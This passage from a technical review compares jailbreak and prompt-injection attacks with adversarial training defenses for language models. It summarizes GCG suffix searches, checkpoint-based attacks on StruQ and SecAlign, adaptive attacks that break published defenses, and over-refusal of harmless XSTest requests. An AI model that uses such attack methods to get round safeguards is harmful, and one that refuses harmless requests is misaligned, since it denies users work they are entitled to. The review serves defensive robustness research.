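The toy game has a value of 0.4, so the suffix-hardened model has an exploitability of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even if the attacker in training knows only suffixes and never gets above 0.1. The rewording-hardened model has an exploitability of 0.3. An even mix of the two has an exploitability of zero, although each model is exploitable alone. (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the figure over both players.)

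An attacker can be exploitable too. One that always uses suffixes succeeds only 10% of the time once the developers respond, which is 0.3 below the value. Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\mu,\pi)=\max_{\mu'}S(\mu',\pi)-\min_{\pi'}S(\mu,\pi')$$

For suffixes against the suffix-hardened model, the gap is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The game's value cancels out of the sum, so we can compute the gap without knowing it. The gap is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. No-regret learning drives the gap for the players' average strategies toward zero.

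Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed the duality gap for monitoring generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. Ordinary loss curves are hard to interpret because each network can undo the other's progress. In one test, a GAN trained on handwritten digits ended up producing only one digit. Its duality gap was flat but above zero, which means training had settled somewhere other than an equilibrium. A defender that has overfitted to one attacker should show the same pattern, provided someone can find the attacks that exploit it.

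Exploitability can change while the model stays the same. If the developers learn to build the compromise model, which lets 30% of either attack through, the value of the toy game falls to 0.3. The suffix-hardened model's exploitability then rises to 0.3, although the worst-case success rate against it is still 0.6. Experimenters usually report success rates. When only harmful requests count, the worst-case success rate equals exploitability, because a model that refuses everything blocks every attack, which makes the game's value zero.

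### Why a failed attack proves little

The maximum in these formulas covers every possible attack, which is too many to search. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that finding the exact duality gap is NP-hard for neural networks. Researchers therefore run the best attack they have. Its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case, as long as the judge doesn't count failed attacks as successes. A low rate may mean that the defender is strong or that the search missed stronger attacks.

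Timbers and colleagues measured this error in games where the exact answer is known. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed player and compared it with "local best response", a shallower search that relies on a hand-written poker rule. In a simplified two-player poker game, the two methods found the following gains, in big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game:

| Fixed player | Exact best response | Trained attacker | Local best response |
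|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Both players are unsophisticated, yet each method missed about a third of one player's weakness, though almost none of the other's. Timbers and colleagues also note that local best response sometimes won less when it could choose from more kinds of bet. A true best response would not do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones.

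### Two tests of the search itself

In tests on language models, the judge may be wrong about what is harmful and the search may miss attacks that work, and the results usually don't separate these two errors. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first error by counting an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They generated 3,552 questions that invite the word and trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to answer without it. On ordinary test questions, all three models avoided the word every time.

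Suffixes found by GCG broke these models almost completely. Kim and colleagues then trained them further, with one of ten such suffixes attached to half of the prompts, and tested them on ten new suffixes. The new suffixes came from a search against the models as they had been before this extra training. Finally, the researchers ran the search again, this time against the retrained models. The table gives the share of answers that contained the word:

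| Retrained model | Ordinary questions | New suffixes from the earlier search | Suffixes found against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Vicuna | 0.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |

The last two columns describe the same models. On Llama-IT, the final search needed suffixes three times as long and 2,300 steps instead of 500, so a researcher who had kept the old settings would probably have reported a perfect defense. Even the longer search failed on Llama-2-chat until the researchers changed the prompt format. The retraining did make attacks require more computation, and it was only one round with ten suffixes, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer loop would fail.

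Running the search for more steps isn't always enough. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. They compared a search for an attack suffix that started from scratch on the finished model with one that worked through checkpoints saved during the defense training, carrying the best suffix from each checkpoint to the next.

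The search from scratch missed weaknesses that the search through checkpoints found. Against a Llama model defended with SecAlign, the search from scratch succeeded on 6% of prompts in its usual 500 steps, and on only slightly more when it had as many steps as the search through checkpoints. Across three models, the search through checkpoints succeeded on up to 96% of prompts against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. On a second, more varied set of 20 prompts, with equal budgets, the rates against the SecAlign-defended Llama model were 80% for the search through checkpoints and 15% for the search from scratch.

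Outsiders don't normally have a developer's checkpoints, but they can sometimes exploit the same weaknesses. One suffix from the audit worked on 63.9% of prompts against a separately released Llama model with a newer version of the defense, but suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models didn't work on it at all.

An attacker that trains alongside the defender attacks every checkpoint as it appears. For example, R2D2 keeps adapting its pool of suffixes to a model that changes a little each round. A fresh attacker is therefore not necessarily a harder test than the one used in training, and it would be safer to use both.

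### Twelve defenses, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each defense. They found these attacks through gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 people. They checked the successful attacks by hand, which guards against a judge counting failed attacks as successes. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

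Three of the twelve defenses used models trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimized inside the training loop, and only against those kinds of attack. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against testing with old attacks than against repeated retraining. However, one of the detectors they broke was trained with a minimax objective, so formulating training as a game was not enough to protect it.

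Their own automated attacks also missed weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The effort was unequal, with hundreds of people compared against one program, but the result shows that the 69% figure underestimated the worst case.

### What an attack costs

Exploitability does not measure how hard the best attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to only one line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to win.

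Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the computation used by attacker and defender, mostly on models that classify text, such as spam filters. In each round of adversarial training, they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But the rate rose smoothly again as the attacker used more computation, with no sign of a level at which the defense became secure.

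For the spam filters, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute the attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Whenever the developers doubled the compute they used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. If, for illustration, the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the developers', each doubling would raise it by only 41%. Larger models took more compute to attack, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. The comparison doesn't account for the fact that developers train the model once, while this attacker has to use compute again for every message.

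Computation isn't the only thing that makes an attacker strong. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran more than 600 pairings of an attacking and a target model, after removing the attackers' own safety training. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each target, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=a+b\,\delta,$$

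where $\delta$ is the attacker's lead in capability and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that target. The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve, and it drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

A fixed attacker is a poor measure of how exploitable successive models are, because its success rate may fall as the targets become more capable, even if a stronger attacker would do as well as before. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective for this reason, while new open models make better attackers against systems already in use.

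Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three kinds of attack by the computation each needs to reach a 50% success rate. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models made suffix search 20 times as expensive, but ready-made prompt templates only 2.8 times. They also tested a Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning for safety, giving each attack ten tries:

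| | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| After safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The safety training helped against rewriting but seems to have hurt against suffixes, much as in the toy game. Ten steps is very short for a suffix search, so both figures in the first column probably understate what a longer search would achieve.

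Attackers can also repeat an attempt. If a prompt works with probability $p$ each time, it works at least once in $N$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The average success rate over many prompts after $N$ tries depends on how $p$ varies among them. An average chance of 1.4% per try gives about even odds after 50 tries only if every prompt has that same chance. If half of the prompts have a $p$ of 2.8% and the rest never work, the average for one try is still 1.4%, but the success rate is 38% after 50 tries and can never exceed 50%.

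Earlier studies fitted a power law to how success grows with repeated tries, and used it to predict the success rate after a thousand tries from the results of a hundred. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. It also attributes an apparent switch to exponential growth after many tries to the small datasets used for the fits. A finite set of prompts has a hardest prompt, and if that prompt sometimes works, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially with more tries. A larger set might contain harder prompts, so forecasts far beyond the tested number of tries are unreliable.

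### Nine rounds of Go

Go avoids many of these difficulties. It is a zero-sum game, its rules determine the winner unambiguously, and it has no trade-off between safety and over-refusal. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. An earlier adversary, which amateurs could beat, had won 97% of its games against KataGo by exploiting the program's poor handling of stones connected in a loop.

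Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new, frozen version. KataGo learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games with a moderate amount of search before each move.

The final version of KataGo was still vulnerable. The last adversary won 42% of games against it even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. A new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defense helped somewhat.

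If the players take each color equally often, the value of Go is a 50% win rate. The 81% win rate therefore proves an exploitability of at least 0.31 at that level of search. The 42% win rate is below 50%, so it doesn't prove any exploitability by itself, although a superhuman program should hardly ever lose to such an opponent.

Almost all of the adversaries' successful strategies used variations on the same loop of stones. A human who understood the trick could handle every variation, but KataGo seemed to learn each one separately. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or a population method such as PSRO, might work.

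### Cross-play tables

Cross-play means testing every saved attacker against every saved defender, including pairs that never met in training. In the toy game, suppose that the developers alternate between the two specialists and that each attacker is the best response to the defender of the same number. The attack success rates are then:

| | Attacker 1 (rewording) | Attacker 2 (suffixes) | Attacker 3 (rewording) | Attacker 4 (suffixes) |
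|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (suffix-hardened) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defender 2 (rewording-hardened) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Defender 3 (suffix-hardened) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defender 4 (rewording-hardened) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The diagonal, where each attacker faces the defender it trained against, has only high rates. The cycle appears in the rest of the table, where defender 3 resists attacker 2, which it has just trained against, but loses to attacker 1. In a longer table, high and low rates form diagonal bands.

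With steady progress, new defenders resist all earlier attackers and new attackers beat all earlier defenders, so the rates are low on one side of the table's diagonal and high on the other. Tseng and colleagues largely found this pattern in Go. Their loop was not cycling, but another attack could still succeed after each round. Such a table shows that both sides are improving, but it doesn't show whether either is close to equilibrium.

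Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, saw cycling when they evolved simulated predator and prey robots. The prey alternated between waiting by a wall and moving fast, while the predators alternated between chasing and lying in wait. One prey strategy appeared at generation 21, disappeared after 15 generations, and returned at generations 58 and 98. The strategies cycled even though each robot was scored against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The prey also evolved a compromise that worked fairly well against both kinds of predator, but a specialist eventually replaced it, just as alternating best responses skip the compromise model in the toy game.

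Real tables are often hard to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, looked at 22 published plots of current players against their opponents' ancestors. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of blocks and stripes; none had regular bands. Their rock-paper-scissors experiments showed that a tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random drift. They recommend also looking at the strategies themselves. For a language model, that could mean recording which kinds of attack succeed in each round and whether old kinds return.

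The same table gives an estimate of the duality gap with little computation. For any pair, the estimate is the highest success rate in the defender's row minus the lowest in the attacker's column. Grnarova and colleagues tried a version of this with saved GAN checkpoints. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) used similar tournaments between past and future checkpoints to track progress. For defender 4 and attacker 4, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which equals the true gap. But if the attacker had only ever learned suffixes and the defender had stayed suffix-hardened, every entry would be 0.1 and the estimate would be zero, while the true gap is 0.5.

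Detecting this kind of overfitting requires opponents from outside the run. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds and then paired players from different runs. In one small game, players lost 34.2% of their reward on average when paired with a player from another run. In two other games there was no such loss. For a defender, the warning sign is that attackers from other runs succeed more often than attackers from its own. Yu and colleagues found that old attackers almost never beat later defenders, but all their checkpoints came from a single run, so their matches could not have revealed this problem. Even attackers from separate runs can miss the same weaknesses, for instance if they can all produce only suffixes.

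## Training against optimized suffixes

Researchers have run many outside attacks on models trained against optimized suffixes, which makes these models a good place to look for overfitting. Such a model can overfit in at least three ways:

- Overfitting to strings means that the model resists the suffixes it trained on but fails when the same search finds new ones.
- Overfitting to the search method means that it resists whatever that search finds but fails against suffixes from a different search.
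- Overfitting to the attack family means that it resists suffixes in general but fails against other attacks, such as requests that a language model has reworded.

Most of these tests examine only the finished model, so they can reveal overfitting but not cycling.

### Training without the search

Searching for suffixes takes a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* allowed 513,000 model evaluations for an attack: 500 search steps on each of two models, with 513 evaluations per step. An attack on an image classifier may need only one to five gradient computations. The researchers considered the search too slow to run during training, so they trained on harmful prompts written by people and used optimized suffixes only for testing.

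They fine-tuned LLaMA, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions, and a fifth of the time they substituted a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. They also tried adding the harmful prompts later, in 500 further training steps:

| Training data | Harmful requests answered without a suffix | With a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% |
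| Harmful prompts added afterwards | 89% | 95% |

The training failed because the models had barely learned to refuse, not because they overfit. They still answered at least 89% of harmful requests without any attack, which left few refusals for the suffix to overturn.

A harsher version also trained the model away from the harmful answer that came with each prompt. The model then responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When the training mixture contained fewer harmful prompts, it repeated a single token instead.

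Mazeika and colleagues point out that the attacker in this experiment never adapted to the model. Their method, R2D2, runs the suffix search during training.

### A weak search in the loop

R2D2 gives five steps of GCG to eight of its 180 stored prompts in each of its 500 rounds, so the average number of search steps per place in the pool is

$$\frac{500\times 8\times 5}{180}\approx 111,$$

compared with 500 steps in a standard attack. Most prompts get far fewer than 111, because the program replaces 36 of them every 50 rounds. Nine replacements before the end of training bring the total to 504 prompts, which leaves about 40 steps for each.

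*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,000 rounds for R2D2 instead of 500. Each prompt would still get only about 50 steps on average, because more rounds also mean more replacements. Those steps are also spread out, with about 22 rounds between a prompt's turns, and the model changes in that time.

At 20 minutes per full attack, attacking eight prompts from scratch in each of 500 rounds would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for R2D2's whole training run.

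Training against the weak search still produced a defender that withstands the full search. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, previously among the most resistant models. (The figures in their full results are 5.5% and 32.5%.) The suffixes in the test were new, so the model had not overfitted to particular strings.

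The full results cover many other attacks. Zephyr, a model trained from the same base without R2D2, is the natural comparison:

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| PEZ, another token search | 62.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
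| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, which explores a tree of such rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 did well against the other token searches. This is only modest evidence against overfitting to the search method, because GCG was developed from AutoPrompt, and PEZ is weak even against Llama 2. The evidence that R2D2 overfit to the attack family is much stronger, since TAP succeeded almost as often against it as against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that robust training may need several different attacks.

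Adding an optimized suffix even seems to lower the attacker's chances of success. Plain requests, with no attack, obtained a harmful answer from the R2D2 model 14.2% of the time, more than twice as often as GCG. The difference was especially large for requests that came with a supporting text, where plain requests succeeded 48% of the time and GCG 21%.

The training data are a likely explanation. Every prompt from the attack pool was meant to be refused, and none of the harmless conversations contained optimized suffixes, so the model could lower its loss by treating a strange string as a sign of danger without learning much about the request itself.

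Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the wording of requests. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and the R2D2 model refused even "Tell me a story". It accepted more politely worded requests, including a harmful one. The model had overfitted to the training requests rather than to the attack, and a new suffix search would not reveal this. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they chatted with their own models.

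Standard knowledge tests missed the problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. The model was useful without the template and resistant with it, so it could score well on separate tests of usefulness and safety.

### Replacing the search with small perturbations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix search with an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Their method, CAT, keeps the words of a harmful prompt and adds a small perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token. The attacker takes ten steps of the form

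$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{(k)})\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is a harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each perturbation has to stay within a ball whose radius is 5% to 10% of the size of a typical embedding. The defender then trains toward a fixed refusal and away from $\hat y$, as in R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a setting in which R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-f)$, where $f$ is the probability of the harmful text, gave a robust and usable model. The gradient of this loss with respect to $\log f$ is $f/(1-f)$, so if $f$ is one in a thousand, the push away from the text is only about a thousandth as strong as with a loss of $\log f$. Long texts have far smaller probabilities than that. Xhonneux and colleagues used $\log f$ instead, with a cutoff because training could otherwise keep lowering it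 indefinitely.

A second method, CAPO, compares the refusal $y$ with the harmful answer directly. It computes how much training has raised the refusal's advantage over a reference model $f_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The loss is $(h-1/2\beta)^2$, where $h$ is the advantage and $\beta$ is a setting. Raising the advantage above $1/2\beta$ would increase the loss, so beyond that point training does not push the model further from the reference. CAPO therefore needs no separate data on harmless conversations.

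Robustness to these perturbations carried over to attacks that use real prompts. A small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO resisted every attack by GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 test requests, but PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT. When the researchers left out the perturbations and ran CAPO on another model, its robustness did not improve.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest using embedding attacks, which take less compute, to estimate the result of GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models, all variants of Gemma.

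Sheshadri and colleagues moved the perturbations deeper into the network. Their strongest defense against jailbreaks combines refusal training with attacks on the embeddings and on the activations at four layers. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

| | Original model | Refusal training only | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
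| Prefilling (starting the model's answer for it) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The perturbations matter more against PAIR, which became more effective after refusal training alone. This supports the hypothesis that training against attacks on internal representations also helps against other kinds of attack, though Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

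The difference in compute between R2D2 and these methods depends on how it is measured. Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times as many passes through the model for R2D2 as for CAPO, assuming 2,000 rounds for R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues count over 700 times as many passes for R2D2 as for their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, presumably because GCG can evaluate hundreds of candidate suffixes in parallel. The gap in dollars is smaller still. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and about $8 with latent adversarial training.

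### New attacks on the trained models

*MixAT* also attacked the models that the earlier researchers had released, and retrained others with their public code. A version of Llama 3 8B retrained with CAT shows overfitting to the attack family very clearly:

| Attack | Original Llama 3 | After training with CAT |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% |

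Although CAT's attacker never searched for a suffix, training against it made the model more robust to suffix attacks, but not to rewording. A fully rewritten request evidently falls outside the small ball around the original embeddings that the perturbations cover. Using these perturbations reduces the compute needed for training, but the defender can still overfit to them.

The released Llama 3 model from Sheshadri and colleagues did better. GCG never succeeded on the 40 test requests, and PAIR succeeded on 20%. But the model gave a harmful answer to 40% of the requests under at least one of seven kinds of prompt. When *MixAT* trained its own copy with the official code, that figure was 67.5%, so the released model's robustness is hard to reproduce.

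Results for attacks by language models vary widely between studies. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 48% for Mazeika and colleagues and 40% for Xhonneux and colleagues, but only 7.5% in *MixAT*. PAP, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, succeeded against R2D2 24.3% of the time in Mazeika and colleagues' tests and 65% of the time in *MixAT*. These gaps are too large to be chance, even with 40 requests, and probably reflect differences in how the researchers ran the attacks. But all three studies found that some form of rewording worked much better against R2D2 than GCG did.

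### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give the attacker more freedom, but training against them takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the suffixes in training can be much shorter than those in the attack. They claim that the training length only needs to grow with $\sqrt M$ to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

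The proof concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with only linear steps. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift each added input by a limited distance.

Training against this attacker makes the model respond less strongly to its examples. The reduction depends on

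$$\psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is their average squared length. If the suffix is short compared with the prompt, $\psi(M)$ is roughly proportional to $(M/N)^2$. In the bound on the error, the part due to the attack grows with $\psi(M_{\text{test}})$, because a longer suffix does more damage. It shrinks with the square of $\psi(M_{\text{train}})$, because the model's response is inversely proportional to $\psi(M_{\text{train}})$ and the loss squares the error. Leaving out constants, this part is

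$$\frac{(M_{\text{test}}/N)^2}{(M_{\text{train}}/N)^4}=N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4.$$

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this expression the same. For example, if attacks grow from 20 to 120 tokens, training suffixes would need about 49 tokens instead of 120.

The bound also includes a term, $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, that training can't remove. A model that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would have an error of only $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, and no attack could affect it. This model is the counterpart of a language model that refuses every request, and training against longer suffixes moves the solution toward it. The theorem describes how quickly the effect of the attack can shrink, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model is any better than one that ignores its input.

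Fu and colleagues trained each of five real models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. For every model, the correlation between GCG's success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. On Vicuna, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

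The practical result is more convincing than the square-root relationship. Any quantity that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with success, including the plain ratio of the two. Longer suffixes are also harder to search for. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* notes that a search with a fixed budget can try only a limited number of strings, even when a longer suffix allows many more. The tests with 120 tokens may therefore understate what a more thorough search would find, as shorter searches did in the experiments with the word "purple".

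Fu and colleagues also tried four other suffix searches. Two of them almost never succeeded after training. The other two, BEAST and GCQ, gave mixed results. On Llama 3, the correlation with the length ratio was 0.76 for GCG but only 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Longer training suffixes made this model more resistant to GCG, the search used in training, but had no clear benefit against BEAST and GCQ. This is the best evidence here of overfitting to the search method, but it is only partial because training still kept the other searches' success rates at 50% or less.

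Against attacks without a suffix, the benefit depended on the attack:

| | No adversarial training | 5-token suffixes | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5 | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception on Vicuna | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |

Training on 20-token suffixes completely stopped DeepInception, which uses a ready-made fictional scenario. It also made PAIR less successful, but training on longer suffixes brought no further improvement. A model can evidently learn something general about refusing from suffix training, but it doesn't necessarily learn more from a stronger suffix attacker.

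### Training on several attacks at once

*MixAT* combines rewording with small perturbations. A language model first rewrites each harmful request using one of PAP's 40 persuasive strategies. The attacker then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request, so its set of allowed inputs is

$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains the rewritten versions of $x$. The set consists of a ball around every rewritten request, instead of a single ball around the original. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and the other half use plain ones. With too few plain requests, the model became less likely to refuse them.

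A variant called DualAT trains on both attacks but never applies them to the same prompt. Another variant of MixAT uses GCG suffixes in 10% of the training prompts, each found in 100 search steps. The table compares these methods and training on rewritten requests alone, all on Zephyr. The third column counts the requests for which at least one of the seven kinds of prompt worked, and the last gives the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal.

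| Training | GCG | PAP | At least one of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

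The model trained only on rewritten requests has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to R2D2. It resists persuasion but remains vulnerable to suffixes, and the two models closely resemble the specialists in the toy game. On Llama 3, training on rewritten requests alone didn't reduce GCG's success rate, which was 47.5% before training and 52.5% after.

Combining the attacks removes most of this conflict. MixAT with GCG matches or beats the rewording specialist on PAP and trails R2D2 on GCG by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. If only these two attacks counted, the combined model would be very close to a dominant strategy. This is encouraging for the training loop because it suggests that one model of this size can learn both defenses.

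MixAT's training used only PAP's rewritten requests, but PAIR and TAP never succeeded against the Zephyr model either, so the defense generalizes beyond the exact method it trained on. All three methods use a language model to reword a request, so this result doesn't rule out overfitting to that broader family. The tests included no long conversations, for example.

Adding GCG also raised MixAT's training time for Zephyr from about 2 hours to 16 on the same hardware, and its estimated cost from about $11 to $80. That cost is still lower than the estimate for R2D2, because only a tenth of the prompts needed a suffix search.

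A further experiment tested whether the training attacks have to adapt to the defender. When the researchers generated them all in advance, using the model as it was before adversarial training, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests on Llama 3, compared with 25% for ordinary MixAT. The defender had overfitted to a fixed set of attacked inputs. Both versions trained against the same kinds of attack, so using a variety of attacks can't fully make up for failing to adapt them to the defender.

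### The price in harmless requests

Zou and colleagues had warned that defenses against adversarial images are almost never used in practice, partly because they make the model worse at its ordinary work. In language models, much of that decline is over-refusal. In the Zephyr comparison, the model trained with R2D2 answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests, while the one trained with MixAT answered 74%. But MixAT cut Llama 3's rate from 98% to 40%, and two larger Qwen models trained with it answered 40% and 47%.

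Liu and colleagues found an even more extreme case in their comparison for Self-RedTeam. On Llama 3.1 8B, training against continuous perturbations reduced compliance with XSTest requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

The choice of harmless requests can hide how often a model refuses them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. On XSTest, the released model complied with only 63.6%. XSTest is harder because its requests are written to resemble dangerous ones, so a defender that has learned to refuse at any sign of danger will fail it.

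Differences in over-refusal also make it hard to tell which method is better. A method may have a lower attack success rate simply because its settings make the model more cautious. *MixAT* offers a way to compare methods more fairly. It stores the changes from training in an adapter, so the researchers could multiply those changes by a factor $\lambda$ and measure safety and usefulness at each value:

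$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Here $W_0$ contains the original weights and $AB$ the changes. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1.5, attacks on Zephyr succeeded less often, but the model also became less useful and refused harmless requests much more often once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. The attack success rate fell faster for MixAT than for CAT, while MixAT's usefulness was similar or better throughout. This is stronger evidence for combining attacks than a comparison of two finished models, because greater caution alone can't explain the difference. For MixAT, values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, so developers can adjust the balance between the two after training without running the attacks again.

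## Training against attackers that learn

A suffix search works the same way in every round of training, but an attacker that is a language model and trains alongside the defender can change its whole approach. This makes its success rate harder to interpret. If the rate falls and levels off, the defender may have learned to resist everything such a model could write, or the attacker may have stopped improving.

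Testing against attackers from outside the run helps tell these cases apart, and matching attackers from one round against defenders from another can reveal cycling. Most experiments with learned attackers include some outside attacks, but few include matches between rounds.

### When only one side learns

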